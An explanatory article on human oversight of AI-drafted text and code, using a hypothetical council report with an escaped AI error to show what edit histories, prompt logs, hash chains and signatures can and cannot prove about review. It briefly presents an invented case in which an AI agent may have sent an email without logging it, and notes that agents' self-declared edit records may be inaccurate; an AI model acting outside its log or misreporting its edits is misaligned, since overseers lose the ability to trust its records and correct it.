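# Human oversight of AI-written work, and what edit histories and other provenance logs can show about it

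## Human oversight of AI-written work and the records it leaves

Human oversight of AI-written work means having people examine AI-drafted text or code, and correct or reject it if necessary, before anyone relies on it. Many writing programs keep a record of edits, comments, requests to an AI and the AI's responses. Employers, teachers and auditors can later use that record as evidence that oversight took place. The strength of this evidence depends on what the program records and on what reviewing a text involves.

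Suppose three colleagues at a transport consultancy, Ines, Karl and Ruth, write a 4,000-word report for a city council on replacing its diesel buses with electric ones. They work in a shared editor that has an AI assistant. On Monday Ines asks the assistant to summarise what other cities have spent and saved, and accepts the 600 words it writes. She also asks it for an 800-word background chapter and accepts that too. Karl writes the recommendations himself and on Tuesday shortens two sentences of the AI's summary. On Wednesday Ruth, who heads the team, opens the document and presses the approve button, and the report goes to the council. According to one sentence in the summary, a neighbouring city cut its maintenance costs by 40 per cent, but the study cited there found a cut of 14 per cent.

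The assistant is a form of *generative AI*, software that produces new text, code or images in response to instructions. The colleagues are doing *collaborative knowledge work*, in which several people work together to produce information, such as a report, a policy, a paper or a program. AI used to contribute to such work mostly through text that somebody copied out of a chat window. *Who Asked for This?* (2026), a paper on linking AI edits to the requests behind them, reports that Microsoft Word, Grammarly and several coding tools now offer agents, AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and edit the document directly.

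The editor keeps a *provenance log* for the bus report, a record of who or what made each change to the document, when, and at whose request. The part of the log that shows successive states of the text, and the changes between them, is the *edit history*. The research editor in *TreeWriter* (2026) shows one way entries are made. When its AI proposes an edit, a dialogue box shows the original text on the left and the proposed changes on the right. The author can alter the proposal before accepting it, and the program then saves the accepted revision under a descriptive label. Some writers keep a log largely by hand. An appendix to *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), whose author used two Claude models as writing assistants, lists what the author meant to preserve: the sources of each claim, the instructions that shaped a draft, and the decisions that changed it.

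Ruth's click is a *sign-off*, the recorded act by which a person approves a text for use. Because everything sent to the council goes through her, the consultancy can also say that it has a *human in the loop*, a reviewer through whom each AI output must pass. Both descriptions hold whatever Ruth did before she clicked. She may have carried out a *substantive review*, which is an examination of the content by someone able to judge it and free to change or reject it. In that case, she would have compared the summary with its sources and known enough about bus fleets to judge it. Or she may have glanced at the headings and trusted Ines, which would be a *nominal review*, approval without such examination. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 122 studies on accountability for language models, draws the same distinction between "ceremonial" and substantive review. The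 studies it covers repeatedly warn that review becomes ceremonial when reviewers have too much to read or when the AI's prose is fluent enough.

The 40 per cent figure is an *escaped error*, a mistake from an AI draft that remains after review. It does not prove that Ruth's review was nominal, since careful reviewers miss mistakes too.

### Why organisations want a human reviewer

Part of the reason is that AI text can read well and be wrong. As Chaturvedi and colleagues point out, a database with no matching record returns nothing, whereas a language model will usually produce an answer. The answer's tone is not a reliable sign of whether it has any support. Fluent statements without such support are called hallucinations. The survey cites two mathematical results to argue that better models will not eliminate them. The first is that a model whose probabilities match its training data must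 hallucinate at a rate at least equal to the share of facts that appear only once in that data. The second is that any computable language model must hallucinate on some inputs. A consultancy cannot use either result to predict how often a particular product will err on a particular task. Hallucination rates have fallen from one release to the next, and are lower still in systems that draw on retrieved documents. However, rarer errors are no easier to spot, and may be harder to spot if readers stop expecting them.

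Large professional firms appear to have let such errors through. In June 2026 KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents that it had published eight months earlier. UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London had all told the *Financial Times* that the report described their AI use incorrectly, according to *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026). GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, attributed the mistakes to hallucination. It inferred this from the finished text, and a log of the drafting would be better evidence of the cause. A healthcare report that Deloitte wrote for a Canadian provincial government cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025).

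Organisations also need someone to answer for the text. Chaturvedi and colleagues build on a view of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify what it did, the forum may question and judge it, and the actor may face consequences. The city council is such a forum, and it can summon Ruth but can't usefully summon the AI assistant. Legislators have similar concerns, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems that the act classes as high-risk.

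A sign-off can make someone answerable for errors without helping to catch them. Ruth's name is on the bus report whether or not she read it closely. An organisation that mainly wants a responsible person therefore has little reason to notice when its reviews become a formality, at least until an error surfaces.

### Three questions about the bus report

When the council discovers the mistake, it sends an auditor, who might ask where the text came from, what happened to it afterwards, and whether anyone competent checked it. She can use the log for all three questions, but it is most useful for the first and least useful for the last.

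A log most directly records where text came from. *Humanly* (2026), which presents a writing platform for teachers, conference chairs and others who must judge texts, points out that nobody can tell from the final text alone whether a person typed it, an AI generated it, or the two worked together. Asking the writers is also unreliable. Research cited in *Who Asked for This?* found that people later misremember whether ideas and wording came from them or from an AI, and that correct attribution drops most sharply where the two have mixed their work. In the log, the auditor can look up the sentence about maintenance costs and find that it entered the document on Monday, in an AI response to a request from Ines. The log can show this only for text that came in through the editor. It also records the origin of the wording rather than of the claim, so it may contain nothing on how 14 per cent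 became 40.

The auditor compares each version of the text with the next. She sees that Karl shortened two sentences on Tuesday and left the sentence with the wrong figure unchanged. The record often doesn't show why an editor made a change. Karl may have been cutting for length, or he may have studied the paragraph and decided that only those two sentences needed changing, and either could lead to the same two deletions.

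The log cannot directly show whether anyone competent checked the figure, because that depends on what the reviewer thought and knew. It records Ruth's approval and the time she gave it, but not whether she read with understanding or knew what bus maintenance costs. If a sentence is unchanged, the auditor cannot tell from the edit history alone whether a reviewer checked it and found it correct or never looked at it. Chaturvedi and colleagues make a related point about the text itself, that a log "records production without establishing correctness". To answer her last question, the auditor therefore has to reason from indirect signs or find evidence outside the log.

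### What a reviewer needs

Placing Ruth in the workflow does not by itself make her an effective reviewer. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective when it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because it is deliberate on their account, an organisation has to designate particular people for the role, train them and give them a place in its structure.

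Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person can reliably avert a risk only if some available action would avert it (causal power) and the person is able to carry out that action (self-control), knows that the risk exists and which action would help (epistemic access), and wants to help (fitting intentions). Each condition has a practical meaning for Ruth.

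A reviewer of text has causal power if they have the authority to reject it. Sterz and colleagues exclude people who only observe, and people who have only "pseudo-options" because, for example, the stop button does not work or nobody in the workplace heeds what they do. A reviewer with an approve button but no reject button would obviously lack causal power. A reviewer with a reject button would also lack it if they could not use the button because their director had promised the report to the council for the next day.

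Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to act well in it. For a written document, that takes both the reviewer's own knowledge and information from others. Ruth needs to know enough about bus fleets to find a 40 per cent saving surprising. She also needs the consultancy or the software to give her the cited study, some indication of which passages the AI drafted, and a statement of what she is supposed to check. She needs both because a transport expert without the study might suspect the figure but couldn't correct it, while a newcomer who had the study might never think to open it.

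She also needs time, since tracing a claim to its source takes longer than reading it. Gaube and colleagues list available time, resources and clear responsibilities among the organisational factors that oversight depends on. Time also affects self-control, which includes the ability to stay focused on the task. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which restates the four conditions in everyday language, gives fatigue as an example of what undermines self-control. It describes fitting intentions as being motivated to do the job properly. Such motivation is probably the hardest of the four conditions for an outsider to document.

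Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions (power, access and self-control) are together enough to make someone morally responsible, and that someone who also has fitting intentions is an effective overseer. If Ruth had neither the time to check the report nor the standing to stop it, the council can still contact her as the person who signed it, but it is doubtful that she bears the moral responsibility her signature suggests. Gaube and colleagues warn of this arrangement, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm and everyone else has the illusion of human control.

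These arguments concern what oversight requires. They don't establish how often real reviewers catch an AI's mistakes, and experimental results on that are mixed. Oversight can also begin before a draft is finished. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who work with coding agents and found that the developers also set limits in advance, planned with the agent and watched it work.

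### Where edit histories came from

Programmers built the first edit histories to keep track of their own changes. In *The Source Code Control System*, Rochkind (1975) described a Bell Laboratories tool that pioneered version control. Tichy, in *RCS*, a paper on a later tool of the same kind, defines version control as keeping software with many versions well organised. Rochkind's colleagues had trouble with fixes that reached one version of a program but not another, and with customers whose version nobody could identify. The Bell Laboratories tool stored every change as a "delta" and could rebuild any earlier version by applying the deltas in order. It automatically recorded who made each change and when. The programmer had to type in the reason, and Rochkind complained of entries such as "Another bug" and "Tried again".

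When a program breaks, an experienced programmer asks what changed, and the system was meant to answer that question. Its access controls were there "not so much to prevent sabotage" as to remind conscientious people of what they should leave alone, and Rochkind conceded that a clever programmer could get round them. The design assumed that colleagues were honest, which an auditor can't always assume.

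Track Changes in Microsoft Word records each reviewer's insertions and deletions. Reproof, a software company's blog, dates the feature to the fourth version of Word, in 1987, and it was called Revision Marks up to Word 95, according to Safari Books Online's *Tracking Changes*. The *Track Changes* chapter of the Legal Users' Guide to Microsoft Word explains that lawyers could use it to do on screen what they had done with red marks on a printed page. Ward Cunningham opened the first wiki to the public in 1995. Because visitors could change its pages, they also had to be able to repair them. When four users began deleting large amounts of text in April 2000, others copied it back in. Researchers at IBM later built a tool that used a wiki page's saved versions, which were kept for repairs, to visualize who had contributed what and which passages had survived.

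The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, went further and tried to record review itself. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*, their "Signed-off-by" line shows that the signer helped to develop a patch (a proposed change to the code) or passed it along, so it is not a sign-off in the sense used for Ruth. By 2007 some patches also carried a "Reviewed-by" line, meant to document the oversight they had received. Corbet (2007), in *RFC*, observed that this line had brought little value so far because nobody had discussed what it meant. He proposed that reviewers attest that they had carried out a technical review, had sent their concerns to the submitter and were satisfied with the response, and knew of no serious problem that argued against including the patch. They would not guarantee that the code would work.

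A version of that statement is still in force. Submitters should also remove the "Reviewed-by" line if a patch changes substantially after review, a rule that matters for any approved document. Under that rule, Ruth's approval would lapse if Karl rewrote the summary on Wednesday evening. The line is still a person's word, and the Linux kernel documentation calls it "a statement of opinion". It carries weight because maintainers know which reviewers understand the subject and do thorough work.

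The kernel developers have since extended the scheme to AI. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding a "Signed-off-by" line and makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the policy grew out of a 2025 maintainers' meeting where Sasha Levin promised to write the rules down without committing to enforce them.

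Newer tools record the writing history for use as evidence. The platform in *Humanly* records a writing session and packages it as a sealed certificate, which includes a replay of the session and the results of software that distinguishes typing by hand from automated typing. The certificate is evidence of where a text came from, but the typing detector would not have flagged the 40 per cent figure if Karl had typed it himself.

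## How edits, comments and AI responses are recorded

Some writing programs save a copy of the document now and then, while others save every key press and every request to an AI. What an auditor can learn about the bus report depends on which of these records the consultancy's writing program kept.

### Snapshots and the differences between them

The least detailed edit histories consist of *snapshots*, saved copies of the whole document at one moment. The program stores each copy with a time and usually an account name. It doesn't need to store the changes, because a comparison program, or *diff*, can work them out later from any two copies. A typical diff finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both copies and treats those words as unchanged. It lists the older copy's remaining words as deletions and the newer copy's as insertions.

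Anything that people add and then remove between two snapshots leaves no trace. How much is lost this way depends on how often the program saves. The American Psychological Association's writing tool creates a new version only after the user has changed at least 300 characters, according to the association's *How do I use Version History*. If Karl had only corrected "40" to "14", a tool with that rule would not have created a version. His correction would have appeared in a later version, along with the other changes made by then.

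More frequent saving reduces that loss, but two snapshots still don't determine what happened between them. *Who Asked for This?* has an example in which one snapshot contains the misspelling "recieved" and the next contains "received". Somebody may have corrected the spelling, or deleted the word and had an AI generate a new one. Both histories would produce the same two snapshots, but the new word is an edited version of the old one only if somebody corrected it. The same sentence contains a doubled article, "the the editor", which becomes "the editor". If Karl had typed one "the" and an AI had generated the other, comparing the snapshots couldn't show whose was left.

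The ambiguity matters more when whole passages change. Suppose an early draft of the bus report had correctly given the maintenance saving as 14 per cent, and the next snapshot had 40. The AI may have altered a correct figure while polishing the paragraph, or Ines may have deleted the paragraph and requested a new one, in which the AI made a fresh mistake. The diff would show "14" deleted and "40" inserted in both cases, but the auditor would look for the cause in different places. Git, the version control system most programmers use, has rules of thumb for tracking moved or copied text, but these rely on resemblance, so they can't settle the matter either.

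### Streams of edits and keystroke logs

Editing software can instead record each insertion and deletion as it happens, with its position, its time and the account that made it. The auditor can replay this stream to recover every intermediate state, including a sentence that somebody wrote and deleted within a minute. She can also see whether a person swapped two letters or retyped the word. She gains less when an AI made the edit, because an assistant often replaces a whole passage in one step. The stream then contains one long deletion and one long insertion, from which she can learn little more than she could from two snapshots.

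Users may see a less detailed record than the one the program captured. Google's *More tools for viewing document* (2010) introduced a Google Docs interface that grouped revisions, with a more detailed list one click away. Google's current help page, *Find what's changed in a file*, warns that Docs may occasionally merge revisions. Users can prevent this by naming a version, and a document can have up to 40 named versions. A consultancy that named the version its reviewer approved could at least find that exact text again.

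Track Changes in Word marks edits only while it is switched on, according to Microsoft's *Track changes in Word*. Accepting or rejecting a change removes the mark, and Microsoft's *Accept or reject tracked changes in Word* advises users to clear all marks this way before they share a document. The copy a client receives therefore normally doesn't show which changes somebody accepted, and the auditor would need earlier versions to find out. According to Legal Office Guru's *Why does Track Changes show “Author” for all changes?*, the name on a tracked change comes from a field in Word's settings, which is also why some documents attribute every change to "Author".

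Keystroke logs add a record of each key press and its timing. Writing researchers collect them with a program called Inputlog. A keystroke log can distinguish typed text from pasted text because typed text appears letter by letter, while pasted text appears all at once. It also shows where the writer paused, but not what they were reading or thinking at the time.

Grammarly Authorship offers similar tracking in Google Docs and Word. According to Grammarly's *About Authorship*, the writer has to switch it on, except in Grammarly's own editor, where it starts automatically. The tool distinguishes typed text from pasted text, and has separate categories for typed text that Grammarly's AI later rephrased and typed text that only received grammar corrections. It needs permission to read the clipboard to identify where a pasted passage came from, and without it labels every paste as coming from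 an unknown source. Users need a paid plan to see which website or AI tool a passage came from.

The writer can turn the log into a report and share it. The report contains statistics on sources and writing time, the full text colour-coded by source, and a replay of the writing from start to finish. The replay shows deleted text, the names of websites the writer copied from, and the writer's prompts to AI tools. The writer can leave the replay out.

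Grammarly lists several ways in which the attribution can fail. The tool may miss very fast typing or fail to recognise a new AI product, and in Word its history may become unreliable once a document exceeds 20 pages. It also stores its data separately on each device, so if a writer switches computers, it labels everything they wrote earlier as unknown. Separate storage suits a student writing an essay on one laptop, but for the bus report, Ines, Karl and Ruth would presumably each have a partial log on their own machine.

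### Prompts, responses and comments

If an AI made a change, the obvious place to look for the reason is the request that led to it. Microsoft stores both the prompt and the response when someone uses Copilot, its AI assistant, in Word and other Office programs. The stored response includes citations to any information Copilot based its answer on. With such a record, the auditor could trace the sentence about maintenance costs to the study it drew on and find the 14 per cent there.

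A stored conversation doesn't by itself show what Ines did with the response. She may have accepted all of it, rewritten half or discarded it. If the program keeps conversations apart from the edit history, the auditor has to match the two by time or wording, which gets harder with every later revision. Some research systems store the link between the conversation and the text, and *Who Asked for This?* describes two of them. HaLLMark connects each prompt to the text the writer adopted from the response, and distinguishes help with editing from newly generated text. InkSync keeps a trace of generated content so that somebody can check its facts later.

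The record also loses detail when one prompt contains several requests. If Ines asks the assistant to shorten a paragraph, add a source and fix the grammar, she gets back one revised paragraph, which is recorded as one prompt and one change. Nobody can tell from the record which instruction led to which words. Coding tools have the same problem. The assistant aider can collect several instructions from a programmer's files and carry them out together, and a single revision may then cover them all.

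Comments are remarks attached to a passage, with an author, a time and often a thread of replies. They help an auditor because colleagues tend to explain themselves in them. An auditor would learn far more from a note in which Ruth says she couldn't find the 40 per cent figure in the study than from an unchanged sentence. However, Microsoft's *Edit with Copilot in Word* warns that a comment may disappear when Copilot changes the paragraph around it.

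Google (2026) announced in July that Gemini, its AI assistant, can insert comments in Google Docs on a user's behalf and draft replies to other people's comments. In one sample prompt, a user asks Gemini to reply to a thread and confirm that a launch has approval. Somebody still has to make that request, but an auditor can no longer assume that a person wrote the comments in a thread.

Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2026), in *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, describe a shared editor in which AI agents respond only in comments and never change the text. A co-writer can tag an agent in a comment or add a task to a shared list, and the agent responds in a comment beside the passage. All co-writers can see, edit and rerun the prompts in the task list. For each run, the editor records the text the agent selected, the time, and the reason it gave for commenting.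 That reason is AI-generated, so it may not accurately describe what led the model to comment.

In some systems, an AI also writes the log. *COWRITER* (Amar, Lieber and colleagues, 2026) tested a writing assistant with a component that tracks events in the editor and maintains a "Writing Log" containing the user's goal, a checklist of writing stages and a short timeline. The log helps keep the writer and the AI on course, and it is much quicker to read than thousands of keystrokes. However, it is weaker evidence than a mechanical record because a language model determines what it includes and how it is worded.

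### How Reactant records a request

Reactant, the system that Chang Xiao of Boston University presents in *Who Asked for This?*, combines an AI's account of its edits with a mechanical check. It works on plain text files, including files in LaTeX, a format common in academic writing. A general-purpose AI agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, does the editing. A conventional program called the kernel keeps the record. If Karl used Reactant to shorten a paragraph of the summary, the process would run as follows:

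1. Karl types a tag beside the paragraph, naming an operation ("edit") and giving an instruction ("shorten"). He can add markers that confine the edit to certain words or protect exact wording. Reactant has eight built-in operations, including proofreading and adding citations, and users can define others.
2. The kernel compares the file with the last state it recorded. If the two differ, it records an "unbound" change, one that no request explains. Karl may have typed the new words or pasted them from elsewhere. The kernel then saves the state before the edit and gives the agent a copy to work on.
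3. The agent edits the copy and declares what it did. Its declaration, the "structured edit witness", gives the position and wording of each span that it added, deleted or transformed. For a transformed span, the agent also identifies the earlier wording.
4. The kernel checks the declaration against the states before and after the edit. The words must stand where the agent places them, and the declared edits, together with the unchanged text, must reproduce the new version exactly. The kernel also refuses to install the result if somebody has changed the real file in the meantime.
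5. The kernel stores the declaration with Karl's exact request, both states and, where available, details such as the name of the AI model. It uses the links from one edit to the next to establish each word's *lineage*, the chain that leads from the final text back through earlier wordings.

If Karl had written several tags, the agent would handle them one at a time, so each request would get its own entry. He could then open a viewer called Replay and click on a word to see the request that led to it, or trace a passage back through its versions.

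The kernel verifies only that the declaration is consistent with the saved states, though Xiao calls the protocol "verified". If the agent changed "14" to "40" while shortening the paragraph and declared the change accurately, the declaration would pass. *Who Asked for This?* acknowledges that the record doesn't establish that the agent understood the request or that the resulting text is correct.

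The check doesn't fully remove the snapshot ambiguity either. An agent could declare "received" as a transformation of "recieved", or as a deletion followed by an unrelated addition. Both declarations reproduce the new text, so both would pass. The kernel can therefore reject declarations that don't reproduce the new text, but it can't verify which of the others is true. The agent's declaration is probably still better evidence than a diff, since the agent made the edit and declares it straight afterwards. Xiao did not measure how often the declarations are accurate.

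Xiao used Reactant to help write the paper about it, and reports that the recorded history of the paper's introduction contains 62 states. One is the starting text, 38 resulted from requests to an AI, and 23 are "unbound" changes, which happened between requests. Of the 38 requests, 18 were for general edits, eight for proofreading, six for filling placeholders, four for citations and two for discussion within the document. More than a third of the changes (23 of 61) have no recorded request to explain them, even though the person using Reactant had designed it. These figures count states, not words, so an unbound change might be a single comma or several pasted paragraphs.

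The introduction mentions earlier findings that AI help inside existing applications can support "faster editing". Clicking on "faster" in Replay brings up a request to leave out the name of a cited paper and say how Reactant's design fits with prior findings. Further back, a reader can find a request to cite the original paper instead of a demonstration paper, an earlier request to add the citation, and the request that began the passage. A co-author can thus see how the claim was worded and sourced, but these entries don't show whether anyone opened the cited paper to check that it supports the claim.

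Three of Xiao's colleagues have used Reactant for more than four months. All are experienced academic writers, and each reported at least 100 recorded requests across three or more projects. One was puzzled by a passage in a paper written with a student, traced it through the record to an instruction that had been too vague, and found that the agent had also changed a second file because of it. Another often switched between AI agents and liked having one continuous history. The third usually asked an AI agent to explain from the records why a sentence read as it did, then confirmed the answer in Replay.

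Xiao gathered these accounts mostly in informal conversations, and the paper presents them as examples of use. The three were among a few colleagues Xiao invited to try the system, so they may well like it more than most people would. Without a comparison group, nobody can say whether the system helped them find the origin of a passage faster or more accurately than ordinary version histories or asking their co-authors would have.

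### What current products keep

A consultancy is more likely to use a commercial editor than a research system. The main products all keep some history of the text, but only some let a colleague find out what somebody asked the AI to do.

| Product | Record of the text | Can a colleague read the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Docs | Grouped versions with times and editors | No, conversations with Gemini are private |
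| Microsoft Word | Tracked changes while the feature is on, and earlier versions of files in Microsoft's online storage | Not from the edit history; prompts are in the user's own Copilot history |
| Overleaf | Versions, including comments and tracked changes | Not from the project history |
| Grammarly Authorship | Source of each passage and a replay of the writing | Yes, if the writer shares the replay |
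| Git | Snapshots that programmers choose to save | Only if somebody adds it or uses an extra tool |
| Claude Code checkpoints | State of the files before each prompt | No shared view; the user can see prompts in their own session |

In Google Docs, anyone who can edit a document can open its version history, but people who can only view it can't. On some business and education plans, users can also select a passage and see who edited it. Gemini's suggested edits, however, are at first visible only to the person who requested them, according to an April notice (Google, 2026). Other users of a shared file also can't see that person's conversations with Gemini, according to the February notice that introduced conversation history (Google, 2026). If Ines used Gemini for the summary, Karl and Ruth could see the text she accepted, but not her request or the suggestions she turned down.

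Microsoft changed how Copilot handles edits in 2026, and its documentation is inconsistent. The support page *Edit with Copilot in Word* states that Copilot can't add comments or turn on Track Changes, though Word will track Copilot's edits if the user has already turned it on. But in April, Hendrich (2026) announced in *Copilot in Word* that Copilot could do both, initially for people in an early-access programme. In June, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that it was releasing these features generally, with Copilot's changes visible by default. The support page is probably out of date on this point. Microsoft also keeps earlier versions of files stored in OneDrive or SharePoint, its online storage services, and users can reopen them, according to *View previous versions of Office files*.

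A tracked change by Copilot shows a colleague the new wording, but the prompt goes into the interaction history of the person who wrote it. An employer may have more access than a colleague. Microsoft says that IT administrators can use audit tools to view the logged information for Copilot Chat, its workplace chatbot. Copilot Pages, a separate program for shared pages, is more useful to a co-author because it marks AI-generated text with Copilot's name, the name of the person who prompted it, and the date and time of the edit. Ruth would know whom to ask about a passage, though she would still have to ask what the prompt was.

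Overleaf, an online editor for LaTeX documents, has a history feature that lets co-authors compare versions and see what each of them added. On the free plan, the history covers only the last 24 hours and any labelled versions, according to Overleaf's *History and versioning*. Restoring an old version also restores its comments and tracked changes. A copied project, however, starts with an empty history, and Overleaf's *Track changes and comments in LaTeX* notes that all tracked changes take effect automatically in the copy. A co-author who receives only the copy therefore can't see how the text was edited.

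In Git, a programmer decides when to save a snapshot, or "commit", and writes a message describing it. The command "git blame" shows which commit last changed each line of a file. Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out that this doesn't show whether a person or an AI made the change. Git doesn't record the prompt either, unless the programmer includes it in the message.

Coding agents also keep records, mainly so that users can undo mistakes. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each prompt that the user can return to later. According to Anthropic, the program keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the last checkpoint. It tracks changes that Claude makes with its file-editing tools, but not those it makes by running commands. Anthropic tells users to keep using Git for permanent history and collaboration.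 An auditor reviewing the work six months later would probably find the Git commits but no checkpoints.

Several projects now try to record the AI's contribution in the permanent history. In one of them, Git AI, coding agents report which lines they wrote, and the tool links those lines to the prompt behind them. It doesn't guess from the code's style whether an AI wrote it. A colleague can then trace the code to its prompt, which Git alone doesn't allow, but as in Reactant, the record depends on what the agent reports.

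Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the maker of an AI code editor, proposes a common format for linking lines of code to the AI conversations that produced them. Each record covers a range of lines in a particular commit, and can include the name of the AI model and the web address of the conversation. To find out where a line came from, a programmer uses "git blame" to identify the commit, looks up the record for that commit and file, and finds the range that contains the line.

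The format labels each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown. "Mixed" covers both AI code that a person edited and human code that an AI edited, so the label alone doesn't show whether a person corrected the AI's work. Cursor says the format does not attempt to judge the quality of the code. The format also doesn't specify where to store the records, so this can vary by tool. A record contains the address of a conversation but not its text, so a colleague can read the prompt only if the conversation still exists and they have access to it.

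## Whether the record is complete and unaltered

The auditor gets the log of the bus report from the consultancy she is investigating. Before she relies on it, she needs to know whether anyone has changed it since Wednesday and whether it captured the events that matter. Cryptography can largely settle whether anyone changed the log, but it helps far less in finding events the log never recorded.

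### How a hash chain exposes changes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a *hash*. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a hash.

A *hash chain* uses this to tie each log entry to the entry before it. For entry number i, the program computes

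h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

where H is the hash function, record(i) is the content of the entry, and h(i−1) is the hash of the previous entry. The first entry has no predecessor, so the program uses a fixed starting value, h(0), instead.

The table shows the bus report's log reduced to three entries. The hashes are made up and much shorter than real ones (SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters).

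| Entry | Record | Original hash | Hash after a change to entry 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday: the assistant writes the summary for Ines | 5d1 | 5d1 |
| 2 | Tuesday: Karl shortens two sentences | a07 | 3f9 |
| 3 | Wednesday: Ruth approves the report | c62 | 88e |

Suppose that on Thursday somebody changes entry 2 to "Karl checks the figures and shortens two sentences". When the auditor's software recomputes the chain, entry 1 still gives 5d1, but entry 2 now gives 3f9, which doesn't match the stored a07. Entry 3's hash is calculated partly from entry 2's, so it comes out as 88e instead of c62, although nobody edited Ruth's approval. In a log of 10,000 entries, the same edit would change every later hash. The system in *aiAuthZ* (2026), which controls what AI agents may do, reports the first break in its chain, so an auditor would know where to look.

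But anyone who controls the whole log can recompute its hashes. The consultancy's IT administrator could alter entry 2, then replace a07 with 3f9 and c62 with 88e, which would take a computer a fraction of a second. The new chain would verify, and nothing in it would show that the entry had been altered. *aiAuthZ* acknowledges that only a hash stored somewhere else can reveal such a rewrite.

That hash has to be kept where the administrator can't change it. If the consultancy had emailed c62 to the council on Wednesday, the auditor could compare it with the last hash in the log she receives, 88e, and see that they don't match. This one hash is enough to check all three entries because it depends on every one of them. It also doesn't contain any of the text, so the consultancy can share it without disclosing its drafts.

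A timestamping service can do the same job. The consultancy sends it a hash, and the service returns a signed statement that the hash existed at a particular time. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a way to record what AI agents do. It builds on an existing standard for such timestamps and on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website certificates. The paper warns that when an organisation runs its own append-only log (one that accepts new entries but no changes), others still have to trust the organisation.

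An outside copy protects only the entries made before it. A consultancy that deposits a hash every Friday can still rewrite any entry made since the last deposit. A timestamp also shows only that the entries existed by a certain time, so someone who altered an entry an hour before the deposit would get a valid timestamp on the altered version.

Git links its snapshots by hashes, so if a programmer rewrites the history, colleagues who have their own copies will find that the hashes no longer match. Logs of AI agents' actions often have less protection. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs on a scale from no protection, through append-only and hash-chained, to digitally signed. Only two of the approaches it surveyed made tampering evident or protected their records cryptographically.

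### What a digital signature shows

A signer makes a digital signature with a private key, which is a long secret number. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that somebody with access to the private key signed exactly this content. If Ruth had signed her approval with a key that only she holds, the administrator could recompute the hashes but could not produce her signature on an altered approval.

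In an ordinary shared editor, Ruth has no such key. The program records that somebody who was logged in to her account pressed the button. Even with a key, the evidence identifies only the key or the account, not who was at the keyboard or what they were thinking.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. For one email, the agent's log records a user's confirmation in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has no record of issuing one. Zhao concludes that the log supports only the claim that the interface recorded a confirmation under that user's account. A proper permission would have named the recipient and included a hash of the attachment, but it would not have shown what the approver understood.

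Including the hash is a good idea for documents too. If Ruth's approval contained a hash of the version she approved, the auditor could check whether the council received that version or one that Karl had changed afterwards. The auditor couldn't check this from an entry that only reads "Ruth approved the report".

### What never reaches the log

Every recording system has a *capture boundary*, and whatever happens outside it leaves no entry. Ines might ask a chatbot on her own phone for a paragraph and paste the answer into the report. The editor would record new text from Ines's account, possibly marked as a paste from an unknown source. If she retyped the paragraph, the editor would record ordinary typing. An employer can extend the boundary somewhat, but Microsoft notes that its retention policies cover prompts to some other AI apps only if the organisation has set up a policy to collect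 them. Even Reactant's history of its own paper's introduction contains changes that no request explains.

People also decide and check many things outside the editor. Ines and Karl may have agreed in a meeting to keep the 40 per cent figure because it matched something Karl remembered. Ruth may have printed the report and read it on the train with the cited study beside her. The log would contain a single click on Wednesday, as it would if she had read nothing. Work missing from the log may be careful or careless, so the auditor can't treat a missing entry as proof of neglect.

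Some entries don't identify who acted. If all three colleagues use one login, the log attributes everything to the same account. If an AI agent works under Karl's login, its edits may appear as his. In Zhao's invented case, the firm's outgoing mail server shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, while the agent's log shows three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves the question undecided until another record shows who sent the email.

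Records also expire. Microsoft keeps Copilot audit logs for 180 days by default. Audit logs exported from Anthropic's Claude also go back 180 days. They identify chats but don't include their content, which some administrators can export separately. If the council finds the mistake a year later, the request that produced it may be gone. A hash chain can survive such deletions. The system in *aiAuthZ* erases old content but keeps the hashes, so an auditor could still verify that an entry existed without being able to read all of it.

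An organisation could narrow most of these gaps by recording more and keeping it for longer, at a cost to the writers' privacy.

### What typing rhythm can reveal

Some researchers look at how people type for signs that they are copying text from elsewhere. People who are composing tend to pause before difficult passages to work out what to write, while someone copying a finished text has less reason to pause.

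*Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (Condrey, 2026) measures how closely the length of a pause follows the difficulty of what comes next. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, reports correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. However, the two ranges come largely from different groups of people doing different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. Condrey recommends a study in which the same people do both.

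Condrey also tested a classifier on typing data from 4,971 writers. It separated genuine composition from copied or imitated writing with an AUC of 0.83, which means that, given one genuine and one non-genuine session, it would rank the genuine one as more likely to be genuine about 83 per cent of the time.

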